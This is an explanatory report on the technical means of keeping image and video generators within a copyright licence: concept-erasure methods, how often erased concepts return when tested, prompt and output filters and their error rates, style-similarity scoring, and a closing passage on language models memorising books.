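Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the first widely used methods in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). Later studies call it ESD and still use it for comparison. It relies on the way an image generator follows a prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture *x*, once with the prompt *c* and once without it. The difference between the two predictions points towards whatever the prompt names, and generators normally exaggerate that difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. ESD reverses it:

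1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. For an unfinished picture, the frozen copy makes one prediction with the prompt "Van Gogh" and one with no prompt.
3. The developer trains the edited model to answer "Van Gogh" with

*ε*<sub>new</sub>(*x*, *c*) = *ε*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) − *η* [*ε*<sub>old</sub>(*x*, *c*) − *ε*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)]

where *ε* is the predicted noise and *η* sets the strength of the push. If the words "Van Gogh" move one number in the prediction from 5 to 7, then with *η* = 1 the edited model learns to predict 3.

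ESD pushes the model away from the concept without saying where it should go. Other methods choose a substitute, so that "grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, describe the whole family with one formula. The developer looks for the change in parameters that minimises

*D*(new(target), old(substitute)) + *λ* *D*(new(others), old(others))

where *D* measures how much two models' behaviour differs. The first part makes the edited model treat the target as the original treated the substitute. The second part keeps the model's behaviour on other concepts the same, and *λ* sets how much that matters. The developer has to choose both the substitute and the "others", and both choices affect how much damage the edit does.

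### Editing the link between words and pictures

Fine-tuning takes minutes to hours for each concept. A closed-form edit is faster because it calculates the new parameters directly from a formula. Most such edits change the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. In each of these layers, the model multiplies the prompt's embedding *e* by two tables of numbers to get *K* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*e* and *V* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*e*. It compares *K* with a description *Q* of each region and uses the match to decide how much of *V* the region receives:

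*h* = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The result *h* is the signal from the words to that region at that moment.

Earlier closed-form methods decided what to remove by looking at the prompt's embedding alone. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, look at *h* instead, because it changes as the picture develops. Their method, CASE, works as follows:

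1. The developer writes six short prompts for the concept to erase, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu", and six for each concept to protect.
2. The original model generates pictures from each prompt, starting from ten different patterns of noise, while software records *h* in every cross-attention layer.
3. A standard calculation finds the main directions in the recorded signals. This gives a projection *P*<sub>F</sub> onto the directions that the forbidden concept uses and a projection *P*<sub>R</sub> onto those that the protected concepts use. A projection keeps the part of a signal that lies along certain directions and discards the rest.
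4. The software calculates

*E* = *I* − *P*<sub>F</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>R</sub>)

where *I* leaves a signal unchanged, and replaces *W*<sub>K</sub> with *EW*<sub>K</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub> with *EW*<sub>V</sub>.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *I* − *P*<sub>R</sub> sets aside everything the protected concepts use, *P*<sub>F</sub> isolates the forbidden concept's share of the remainder, and *E* subtracts that share.

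This protects other characters but can leave part of the target character in place. If Pikachu corresponded to a single direction, at an angle *θ* to the protected directions, the edit would leave a fraction cos² *θ* of his signal. At 90 degrees, where he shares nothing with the protected characters, the edit would remove the whole signal, but at 45 degrees half would remain. Moon and colleagues found in practice that protecting more characters made the edit suppress Pikachu less strongly, although the effect was milder than with directions taken from text.

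Using *h* made the edit more general. The researchers took directions from the six short prompts and tested whether these could identify the same concept in prompts with different wording. Directions from the text embeddings identified it in 12% of the new prompts, and directions from *h* in about 66%.

### How often erased concepts return

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish between edits that steer a model around a concept and edits that destroy its ability to produce the concept at all. After the first kind of edit, the words "Van Gogh" no longer lead to his style, but other inputs still can.

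Researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely studied open model from 2022. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of images for any method. When the researchers searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 71%, depending on the method. Methods that perform similarly with ordinary prompts can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist deliberate attempts to recover an erased concept.

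The researchers also examined what the models drew instead of the concept as the edit grew stronger. With some methods, the model consistently drew one closely related replacement, which suggests that the prompt still guided the model but the model could no longer draw the original. Other methods, including ESD, produced varied pictures, much as if the prompt had been blank. The methods in the first group generally resisted the harder tests better, but the two groups were not clearly separated. With STEREO, one of the strongest methods, the rate was 6% in the search test and 21% in another.

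Ordinary users can also supply something other than text, such as a picture to edit. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods on ten everyday objects, such as cats and lorries. Before erasure, the model produced the requested object 96% of the time. After erasure, it produced the object in 15% to 26.5% of images with plain text prompts, but in 93% to 95% in the hardest test with other inputs. A defence added during generation reduced the latter range to between 35% and 54%. Some of those inputs came from pictures of the object, so they already contained part of what the model produced. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model itself had retained the object, but it matters little for a licence, because the service still produced the forbidden image.

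Shi, Wei and colleagues (November 2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited edited models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features. They trained it on the original model, found the features that weakened after erasure, and tested whether supplying those features again would restore the concept. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with a random set of features and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

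They planned to audit 78 combinations of method and concept, and 67 were suitable for the recovery test. The concept came back in 40 of these, but the rate varied sharply with the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Concept recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Painters' styles | 19 | 5 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The recovered characters included *Star Wars* stormtroopers and Spider-Man. Pikachu came back once, and Monet's and Van Gogh's styles never did. These results probably overstate how much survives inside an edited model, because the supplied features carry information from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt left it out. The researchers also ran two versions of the audit, counted a concept as recovered if it came back in either, and adjusted parts of the procedure after seeing test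 results. In a new trial with settings fixed in advance, an erased cat returned in 7 of 48 images, compared with none when random features were used. That result fell short of the researchers' own threshold.

The low numbers for styles don't prove removal either, because a style that seems gone in one audit can reappear in another. A simpler intervention, which added the average difference between the original model's activity with and without the style, restored the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the sparse features had mostly failed.

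The best results come from a defence published in October 2026. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, work with pictures instead of relying mainly on the words that describe them:

1. They took 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same content and layout.
2. They added noise *ε* to the encoded Van Gogh picture *z*<sub>src</sub>, giving *αz*<sub>src</sub> + *σε*, where *α* and *σ* set the amounts of picture and noise.
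3. They trained the model so that removing the noise would lead to the realistic version *z*<sub>ref</sub> instead. Setting the clean result equal to *z*<sub>ref</sub> and solving for the noise gives the prediction that the model must learn:

*ε* + (*α*/*σ*)(*z*<sub>src</sub> − *z*<sub>ref</sub>)

The second term is the difference between the two pictures, so the model learns to treat Van Gogh's brushwork as extra noise and remove it. The model is trained both with and without a prompt, which closes a route to the style that stays open when only the prompt's influence is edited. Another training term keeps the model's handling of the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

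Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with eight earlier methods, using seven kinds of attack. For each earlier method, Van Gogh's style returned in 46% to 88% of cases under the attack that worked best against it. After VisualErase, the style did not return under any attack. When VisualErase was used to remove Taylor Swift's face, the face returned in at most 8% of cases. Image quality on everyday scenes fell only slightly.

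This is a large improvement, and shows that the high return rates of earlier methods are not inevitable. The result covers only one painter and one celebrity, though, and no fictional characters. Earlier defences also looked complete until somebody tried a harder test. STEREO, for example, scored 0% on five of the seven attacks and 4% on the sixth, but 46% on the last. The quality scores come from everyday scenes, so they don't measure whether the model can still imitate Monet after Van Gogh's style is removed.

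### Damage to neighbouring painters and characters

A licensed service needs to keep some characters while it removes others, so this kind of loss matters as much as the return rate. Moon and colleagues measured it by erasing one character at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counting how often a vision model still recognised nine others. For Mickey Mouse, the nine included Stitch, Buzz Lightyear, Pikachu and Snoopy. The figures below are percentages of images. Receler and ESD fine-tune the model, UCE and CASE are closed-form edits, and AdaVD leaves the parameters unchanged and intervenes during generation.

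| Method | Mickey, varied prompts | Mickey, adversarial prompts | Nine other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84 | 57 | 67 |
| Receler | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ESD | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 47 |
| AdaVD | 5 | 61 | 67 |
| CASE | 6 | 10 | 59 |

Receler removed Mickey almost completely but also removed most of the other characters. AdaVD did no visible harm to the others, but Mickey appeared as often as if he had not been erased. CASE best balanced removing Mickey with preserving the other characters, according to its developers' overall score, but Mickey still appeared in about one image in 16.

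Removing a style can do far more harm to other styles than to its target. When the researchers used UCE to erase Picasso, recognition of nine other painters, including Monet and Renoir, fell from 64% to 5%, while Picasso's style still appeared in 48% of images, down from 59%. The result is so extreme that it may partly reflect how the researchers configured UCE. Lu and colleagues found that UCE did the least damage to unrelated concepts of the seven methods they tested.

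The two findings are also compatible, because damage tends to stay close to the target. Zhang and colleagues used the same erasure method throughout and changed only the substitute. Concepts closely related to the target were damaged much more than random ones. Substitutes that overlapped with the target caused little damage but erased it weakly, while distant substitutes erased it strongly but caused the most damage. Siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, worked best. When Spider-Man was erased with a generic substitute, he still appeared in 18.5% of images, and in 33% when the prompt used a synonym. With a sibling as the substitute and other siblings on the protected list, these figures fell to 0% and under 1%, and related characters were almost unaffected. The prompts were ordinary, so it is unclear how well the erasure would hold up under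 harder tests.

It isn't always clear what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether an edit that removes Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. A licence would have to specify this, since Munch's style might be permitted even if a living imitator of Van Gogh had objected to the use of their own.

Characters are particularly difficult to remove. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, call them narrow concepts, because each is a specific member of a broader group that the model should keep. Nudity can be replaced with clothing, but Grumpy Cat, a real cat who became an internet celebrity, differs from other cats only in details. Removing her means changing those details without affecting how the model depicts other cats.

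The researchers erased Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2. After erasure with five earlier methods, the strongest attack brought the three back in 92% to 97% of images, about the same rate as for the unedited model. STEREO cut this to 3% and the researchers' own method, SuMa, to 17%, but both reduced image quality. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the unedited model scored 17, SuMa 22 and STEREO 27. For Van Gogh's style, SuMa lowered the return rate to 5% with hardly any loss of quality.

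Erased characters can return partly because a character occupies more than one point in a model's embedding space. Nguyen and colleagues found that a concept still returned 85% of the time on average after they erased two of its internal representations, but only 3% of the time after they erased three. The choice of substitute also matters. When they chose substitutes very close to the characters, image quality stayed near the original's, but the characters returned in 83% of images.

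### Longer lists and the licence for 200 characters

A service that enforces a licence through erasure has to remove far more than one character. Moon and colleagues erased 1, 10, 50 and then 100 artists' styles together, and automatically scored how well the resulting pictures matched their prompts. A good edit gives low scores for erased styles and high scores for the rest. When the CASE method erased one style, that style scored 16 and the styles it should have kept scored 25. When it erased 100, the erased styles still scored 16 but the others scored under 20, so the gap had shrunk by more than half. The other methods did worse, and one of them, CURE, barely erased anything when the list of styles was long.

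Moon and colleagues ran this test without a list of protected concepts, which probably made the losses larger. Erasing many concepts at once also seems to work better for faces than for styles. Zhang and colleagues divided 200 celebrities into a group to erase and a group to keep. With the substitutes they chose, recognition of the erased group fell from 94% to 13%, while recognition of the others fell only from 93% to 89%. They also found that erasing a celebrity depends on fewer cross-attention layers than erasing a style or an object, which may be why removing one face has less effect on other concepts.

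Every technique in this section starts with a named target and examples of it, whether six prompts or 100 pictures, so even a perfect method would work from a block-list. Erasure therefore cannot confine the hypothetical video service to its 200 characters, because any character nobody listed would stay in the model. Protecting the licensed characters also makes erasure harder, because an unlicensed blue alien who looks like Stitch shares directions with him that the edit must not change.

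In theory, the CASE formula can be turned into an allow-list. If the developer declares every direction forbidden, *P*<sub>F</sub> becomes *I* and the formula reduces to *E* = *P*<sub>R</sub>, so only signals along the protected directions get through. But the licence also allows rain, trees and passers-by, so the developer would have to protect those as well. Any mixture of protected directions would then get through, including the generic cape, mask and pointed ears that together can make Batman. The edit would also change only how words affect the picture, leaving what the rest of the network has learned in place. And a user who describes or uploads an unlicensed character brings back the material that the developer erased.

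### Whole settings

None of these experiments erases a setting. They cover painters, characters, celebrities, logos, everyday objects and nudity, nearly all in still-image models, and several use 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. At most, they target parts of a setting, such as stormtroopers and R2-D2. A model that can no longer draw either might still produce the spaceships, desert towns and corridors that make a picture recognisable as *Star Wars*.

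A proper test for removing a fictional world would be harder to design than one for Mickey Mouse. The researchers would need a list of the places, costumes, props and vehicles that belong to the world, and a way to decide when an image contains enough of them to count. They would also need to check that the model can still produce similar settings. For an edit that removes the city of *Blade Runner 2049*, these would include ordinary neon streets in the rain and San Fransokyo, which the hypothetical licence covers. The three share many features, and the results for Grumpy Cat suggest that it would be hard to remove one without harming the others.

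## Recognising unlicensed styles, characters and settings

Because concept erasure often leaves a character or style recoverable, a service that has to honour a licence also needs filters, software that checks requests or outputs and blocks or changes those that break a rule. The film studios suing Midjourney argue that it could protect their characters this way. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), they point to filtering technology that already blocks "adult content" and "gore". Midjourney answers that it cannot actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to report infringements.

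A filter for the hypothetical video licence has to recognise thousands of characters, styles and settings but still allow 200 of the characters, whereas a gore filter has to recognise only one kind of content.

### One request through three filters

A service can filter the prompt, the generation process or the finished output. For example, a user might ask the hypothetical service for a brooding vigilante in a black cape and a mask with pointed ears.

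The prompt filter comes first. The simplest kind checks the request against a list of forbidden names, and it finds nothing here because the user never wrote "Batman". A better filter uses a language model to match the description to known characters, and it might well flag Batman. But the user may want a new character, so a refusal could be a mistake. The service can instead rewrite the prompt, for example by giving the vigilante a plain hood and a grey coat.

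During generation, the service can add a negative prompt, which is a list of things the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt when the generator compares its two noise predictions:

*ε* = *ε*(*x*, *n*) + *w* [*ε*(*x*, *c*) − *ε*(*x*, *n*)]

Here *x* is the unfinished picture, *c* the user's prompt, *n* the negative prompt and *w* a number greater than 1. If the user's prompt gives 7 for one number in the prediction and the negative prompt gives 6, then with *w* = 3 the result is 9, which is further from the unwanted content than the 7 from the user's prompt alone. The erasure method ESD trains a similar push into the model permanently, whereas a negative prompt affects only one request. For the vigilante, the negative prompt might be "Batman, bat emblem". The service has to suspect Batman before it can write that, so this filter depends on the first one.

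The output filter examines the finished clip. Only this filter can show whether the vigilante turned out to be Batman. It is the most expensive of the three, since the service has already paid to generate the clip and must then check many frames. If the filter finds Batman, the service can withhold the clip or generate another.

### Characters that nobody named

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 50 well-known characters from films, animation and video games appear without being named. Playground v2.5, an open image model, drew about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when it gave only a 60-word description. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario, though someone who types it may not be thinking of him.

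The researchers then tried two defences on prompts that named the characters. One was prompt rewriting, which OpenAI used in its image generator DALL·E 3. The other was a negative prompt containing the character's name and ten associated words. The researchers used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to check whether each character still appeared. The figures are rounded averages over three runs.

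| Defence | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Negative prompt | 21 |
| Rewriting | 14 |
| Both | 4 |

The pictures matched the general idea of the request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, about as well as before. Rewriting often failed because the new prompt kept too many of the character's details. One rewrite of "Mario" removed his name but kept the bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls. The defences worked less well on a video model, where using both cut detections from 28 to 11.

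The judge was right in 82.5% of cases, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a fall from 30 to 4 is much too large for such errors to explain. A more serious limitation is that He and colleagues assumed the service's operator already knew which character to put in the negative prompt. That assumption is reasonable for Mario, but less so for the hero of a small studio's first film, whom the operator may never have heard of.

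### Tests of public services

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They work for Sony, which owns a film studio and a record label. In March 2026 they sent 1,809 prompts to 14 image generators, including three open models they ran on their own computers and 11 commercial services. The prompts covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos, and either named the subject or only described it.

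Every commercial service refused some requests, from about 1% for Stability AI's services to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The open models refused none because they ran without a company's filters. For most of the 14 systems, between 30% and 45% of prompts produced an image with a recognisable character, celebrity or logo.

The filters did much better with names than with descriptions. Two Amazon services and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, but they let most logos through. When prompts only described their subject, the 14 generators refused 7% to 8% of them on average. In one set of 56 example requests for Wonder Woman, the services refused 15, drew her in 40, and produced one image without her.

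The researchers counted recognisable images with an automatic detector that was right only 67.7% of the time and tended to flag protected material that wasn't there. The range of 30% to 45% is therefore rough and may be too high. The refusal rates are more reliable because the services report when they refuse a request.

In October 2026, the startup VN.ai published an audit of 15 models. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of the audit, reports that every model produced protected characters at least once without the prompt naming them. Midjourney v8.1 did worst. VN.ai also looked for "brand safety" violations, such as putting a known character in a violent scene. It found them for 37% of Midjourney's text prompts and in 55% of cases when MiniMax H3 made video from a supplied picture.

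VN.ai specialises in checking AI models for copyright problems, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. "At least once" would also include a model that failed on only one prompt in a thousand. But the result agrees with what Hoag and colleagues found for described characters. The brand safety figures matter for permitted characters too. Disney's agreement with OpenAI excluded drugs and alcohol, so a filter for a licence like that would have to identify Stitch and also check what he is doing.

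### ByteDance's agreement with the film studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, makes a video generator called Seedance and an image generator called Seedream. Seedance 2.0 produced clips with copyrighted characters and famous actors, and in February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) links the letter to a fake clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

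On August 17, the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding covering both generators, which ByteDance offers through TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative app Dreamina. According to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), ByteDance said newer versions had stronger protections, and both sides promised to keep working on safeguards. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the association says ByteDance acted on its feedback.

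Knapp adds that the two sides did not readily share specifics. An outsider judging the safeguards would want to know which characters they cover, whether they check prompts or finished clips, how often they fail and who tests them. Without that information, the best available evidence comes from trying the service. When VN.ai tried Seedance 2.5, it found that the model had improved markedly after the studios' demands but still produced protected characters. So a developer under pressure can reduce the problem, at least for the works the complainants care about.

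Other owners may not benefit in the same way. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, is thinking of suing AI companies after seeing AI images that placed his monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. To protect Scheffler, a filter has to recognise the Gruffalo in places where he never drew the character. Somebody also has to add the Gruffalo to the filter's list, and it is not clear that an agreement with a film trade group would cover a picture-book illustrator's characters.

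### Scoring a style

A character is at least a figure that a filter can look for in one part of a picture. Style runs through the whole picture, so researchers measure it with embeddings that place works in the same style close together. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, built a widely used version called Contrastive Style Descriptors, or CSD:

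1. They collected 511,921 images from the web, with 3,840 tags for artists, movements and media such as watercolour.
2. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to images that share a tag and different embeddings to the rest. For an image *i* and a matching image *j*, training reduces a quantity that, slightly simplified, is

−log [ exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ik</sub>/*τ*) ]

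where *s* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction), *k* runs over the other images in the batch, including the match, and *τ* is 0.1.

3. They also trained the network to give similar embeddings to flipped, rotated and resized versions of the same image. Networks that recognise objects usually learn to ignore changes of colour and blurring as well, but the researchers left those out because they alter the style.
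4. To score a new image against an artist, they averaged the embeddings of the artist's works and calculated the similarity between the image and that average.

Suppose a Monet has a similarity of 0.8 to another Monet and 0.5 to a Picasso. The quantity in step 2 is then about 0.05. If both similarities were 0.5, it would be 0.69, and training would change the network to separate the two values.

Somepalli and colleagues examined generated images for 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present. A service could block images that score above 0.8, but it would still need a policy for scores from 0.5 to 0.8.

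In a test on paintings by 1,119 artists, the painting CSD picked as the closest match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing. In a separate matching test, untrained people did worse than CSD. CSD repeatedly confused the Impressionists Claude Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau with one another, and did the same with the Cubists Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque.

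With images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the closest match was by the artist named in the prompt only 24.5% of the time for simple prompts, and 5.7% for prompts written by real users. Some of this drop occurs because the generator fails to imitate the artist, in which case the picture should not match. Users' prompts are also more complicated and can name several artists. In a small trial of prompts with two artists, the picture mostly took on the style that the generator was better at imitating. A prompt that names one painter who has consented and another who has refused might therefore produce a picture that scores only moderately for the second.

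Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, treat style as a property of a body of work. Their tool, ArtSavant, compares pictures with a reference set of 372 artists, each with at least 100 works. Its more accurate component identified the artist of a single painting 72.8% of the time. It identified 89.3% of artists when it classified many paintings by each one and required at least half of the predictions to agree. Without that agreement, it could abstain. The artists it missed had close imitators or contemporaries. One was Palma il Giovane, whose work differs little from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

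An output filter usually has to judge one picture at a time, so 72.8% is the more relevant figure. It was measured only on artists in the reference set, and a painting by anyone else has no correct answer among the 372 options. Adding an artist takes only a few minutes of retraining, but the service's operator first has to know that the artist exists and obtain enough of their work.

### Artists who resemble each other

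Average accuracy hides large differences between artists. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, proposes a simple check to run before anyone relies on CSD scores. For an artist *k*, let *w*<sub>k</sub> be the median similarity between the artist's own works, and *c*<sub>k</sub> the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest rival. The discrimination gap is

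*g*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> − *c*<sub>k</sub>

If the gap is negative, the rival's works are typically closer to the artist's than the artist's own works are to each other. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin, for example, both painted Russian forests in the nineteenth century. Levitan's works have a median similarity of 0.289 to one another and 0.319 to Shishkin's, so his gap is −0.030. A high score for Levitan therefore cannot show that a picture imitates him in particular.

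The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists, though many of these cases were borderline and other ways of calculating the gap gave counts from 13 to 31. The check still predicted the results for generated images well. Frochte asked four image models to imitate four artists with a positive gap and four with a negative one. The intended artist scored highest for 88 of 95 images in the first group and for 1 of 92 in the second. Poor image generation could not fully explain this difference, because even after fine-tuning on the works of artists with negative gaps, at least 85% of the images still scored closer to the rival.

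Some of these errors have a remedy. Francisco Goya was the closest rival of seven different artists, partly because his works lie so close together that their average similarity to many others is high. A corrected score allows for this:

2*s*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*A*)

where *s*(*x*, *A*) is the average similarity between the picture *x* and the artist's works *A*, *r*(*x*) is the picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours, and *r*(*A*) is the same quantity averaged over the artist's works. When Frochte scored each picture against an artist's whole set of works, this correction cut the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4. It also helps to compare oil paintings only with oil paintings, because CSD reacts strongly to technique.

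Artists of the same tradition remain hard to separate. Frochte found overlaps between them with all four embedding networks in the study, so a different network may not solve the problem. Other kinds of measure, such as *DiffSim* (2024), which compares images using a diffusion model without fine-tuning, do not remove the similarities between painters.

The hypothetical licence forbids imitation of living artists without their consent. Suppose a living painter works in Levitan's manner. Levitan died in 1900 and anyone may imitate him, so a filter that blocks everything close to the living painter would also block permitted imitations of Levitan. If the service raises the similarity threshold to allow them, some imitations of the living painter will get through too.

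### When every part of a setting is generic

The request for a neon city in the rain is even harder to screen. Each element is generic, so a filter can only block the clip if it assesses the elements together rather than one at a time.

ArtSavant's second component does something like this for painters. It labels each picture with tags from a list of 260, then looks for combinations that occur in only one artist's work. Many artists use simple colours, but fewer combine them with an Impressionist style, and longer combinations are rarer. Given sets of works, it identified 61.6% of artists. It is less accurate than the first component, but a person can see which tags led to the answer.

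A similar tool could list the features of a fictional city, but a match on all of them may show only that the clip belongs to the same genre, because the features of a genre tend to occur together. A film-maker who wants a gloomy future, for example, often chooses neon, rain and crowded towers. Elon Musk makes much the same argument in *Alcon v. Tesla* about the 12 elements that Alcon lists. If the features were independent, a full match would be strong evidence of a copy. Suppose that each of six independent features appears in one in five fictional cities. Only one city in 15,625 would then have all six.

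The painters' tags have a related weakness, because whether a combination looks unique depends on the reference set and on how the software assigns the tags. "Landscape, simple colors, impressionistic" was unique to Loiseau among the 372 artists, although a person might apply those words to much of Monet's work.

A filter could instead look for a few unmistakable objects, such as a particular car or tower. This would work for the Batmobile, but not for a view of an unlicensed city without such objects. Comparing the whole frame with film stills would catch a close copy of one shot but could miss a new street in the same city. The filter would also have to allow San Fransokyo, which is licensed.

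Neither He's 50 characters nor the 201 subjects in the Sony test include a setting. A useful test of settings would need new views of protected cities, views of generic cities in the same genre, and people's judgements of which is which. People would probably disagree about some of the views, and then the contract would have to specify how much resemblance is too much.

### Ten million images a day

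Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes at a large scale. Suppose a service generates 10 million images a day and 0.5% of them (50,000) fall outside its licence. The output filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted images.

The filter stops 47,500 forbidden images and misses 2,500. It also blocks 99,500 of the 9,950,000 permitted ones. So about two thirds of the blocked images are permitted ones, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because permitted images are far more common.

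The service can change these numbers by moving its threshold. If it blocks images at a lower similarity score, it will miss fewer forbidden ones but stop more permitted ones. These rates are also invented:

| Threshold | Forbidden images caught | Permitted images blocked | Missed per day | Wrongly blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 2,500 | 99,500 |
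| Low | 99% | 5% | 500 | 497,500 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops another 2,000 forbidden images but blocks another 398,000 permitted ones, or 199 for each additional forbidden image stopped. A studio that cares about every unlicensed image of Batman might prefer the low threshold, but the service's customers probably would not.

Staff could review the blocked images and release the permitted ones. The middle threshold blocks 147,000 images a day, so at one minute each, the review would take about 306 people working eight-hour shifts. They would not see the 2,500 images that the filter missed.

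Published detectors perform much worse than these invented rates. Hoag and colleagues' scores for their best detector imply that it flagged about 86% of images that showed the intended subject and 48% of those that did not. At those rates, the service would miss about 7,000 forbidden images a day and wrongly block 4.8 million. This comparison is too harsh, because many of the test images were failed attempts to draw a protected subject, which are harder to judge than an ordinary picture of trees. Some may also have shown a different protected subject, in which case the detector was right to flag them. Still, the test suggests that nobody should assume a false-alarm rate of 1% without measuring it.

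### Why a filter cannot clear an image

A filter can give good evidence that an image resembles Batman, because it can produce a picture of Batman for a person to compare. It cannot give the same kind of evidence that an image resembles nothing unlicensed. The filter calculates the highest similarity between the output *x* and anything in its reference set, *R*:

max<sub>b in R</sub> *s*(*x*, *b*)

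A high value identifies a particular work, but a low value means only that nothing in *R* is close. *R* will always lack some works, such as those by painters who have never put their pictures online.

Enlarging the reference set helps with missing works but makes it more likely that the score cannot separate an artist from a rival. Adding artists can turn a positive discrimination gap negative but never the reverse, because *c*<sub>k</sub> is the highest value among all rivals. In one large collection, Frochte found negative gaps for 11.3% of artists when comparing 89 at a time and for 39.4% when comparing all 1,639.

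False alarms grow as well. If each comparison has a probability *α* of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match among *n* works is

1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>n</sup>

With an invented *α* of one in 10,000 and 10,000 works, this is 63%. The true figure would usually be lower, because real comparisons are not independent. A picture that resembles one Impressionist, for example, tends to resemble others. A service can raise its threshold as the list grows, but then it will miss more of the works on the list.

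A service may reasonably check only for famous works, because generators draw these more readily. In the Sony test, recognisable images were 1.7 times as common for the more popular subjects as for the less popular ones. A good list of famous characters could therefore prevent a large share of violations. But it would still be a block-list, and the hypothetical licence also forbids obscure characters.

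The same limit applies to commercial risk scores. A startup called CopySight scans images and video for faces, logos and other features and gives each a "Copy Score", which it hopes will become an industry standard (Cheng, 2026, *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*). Such a score can help a studio decide which clips its lawyers should examine first. The lawyers would still have to judge whether a resemblance is unlawful, which the intellectual property lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Government is "not so simple". A reassuring score from any such tool means only that the software found no close match among the things it can recognise. The clip may still contain other people's property, and even if it does not, the model may have learned from such property.

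## Mathematical guarantees against copying

A filter can catch only works in its reference set. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to build models in a way that lets them prove, before anyone uses the model, that it is unlikely to copy any work in its training data. This aim is narrower than keeping a model inside a licence, but it covers works that no reference set includes.

### Books and songs inside models

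Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of particular books language models have memorised. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters are public:

1. They took a passage of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gave the model the first 50.
2. They calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each correct token.
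3. They counted the passage as memorised if the result was at least 0.1%.
4. They moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book.

The threshold is stricter than it looks, because even a model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance would reproduce the whole sequence with a probability of only about 0.5%. When the researchers tested books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to 0.1%.

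Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Passages that it would continue correctly at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model could reproduce nearly the whole book. Such cases are hidden in the average, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the collection that the books came from.

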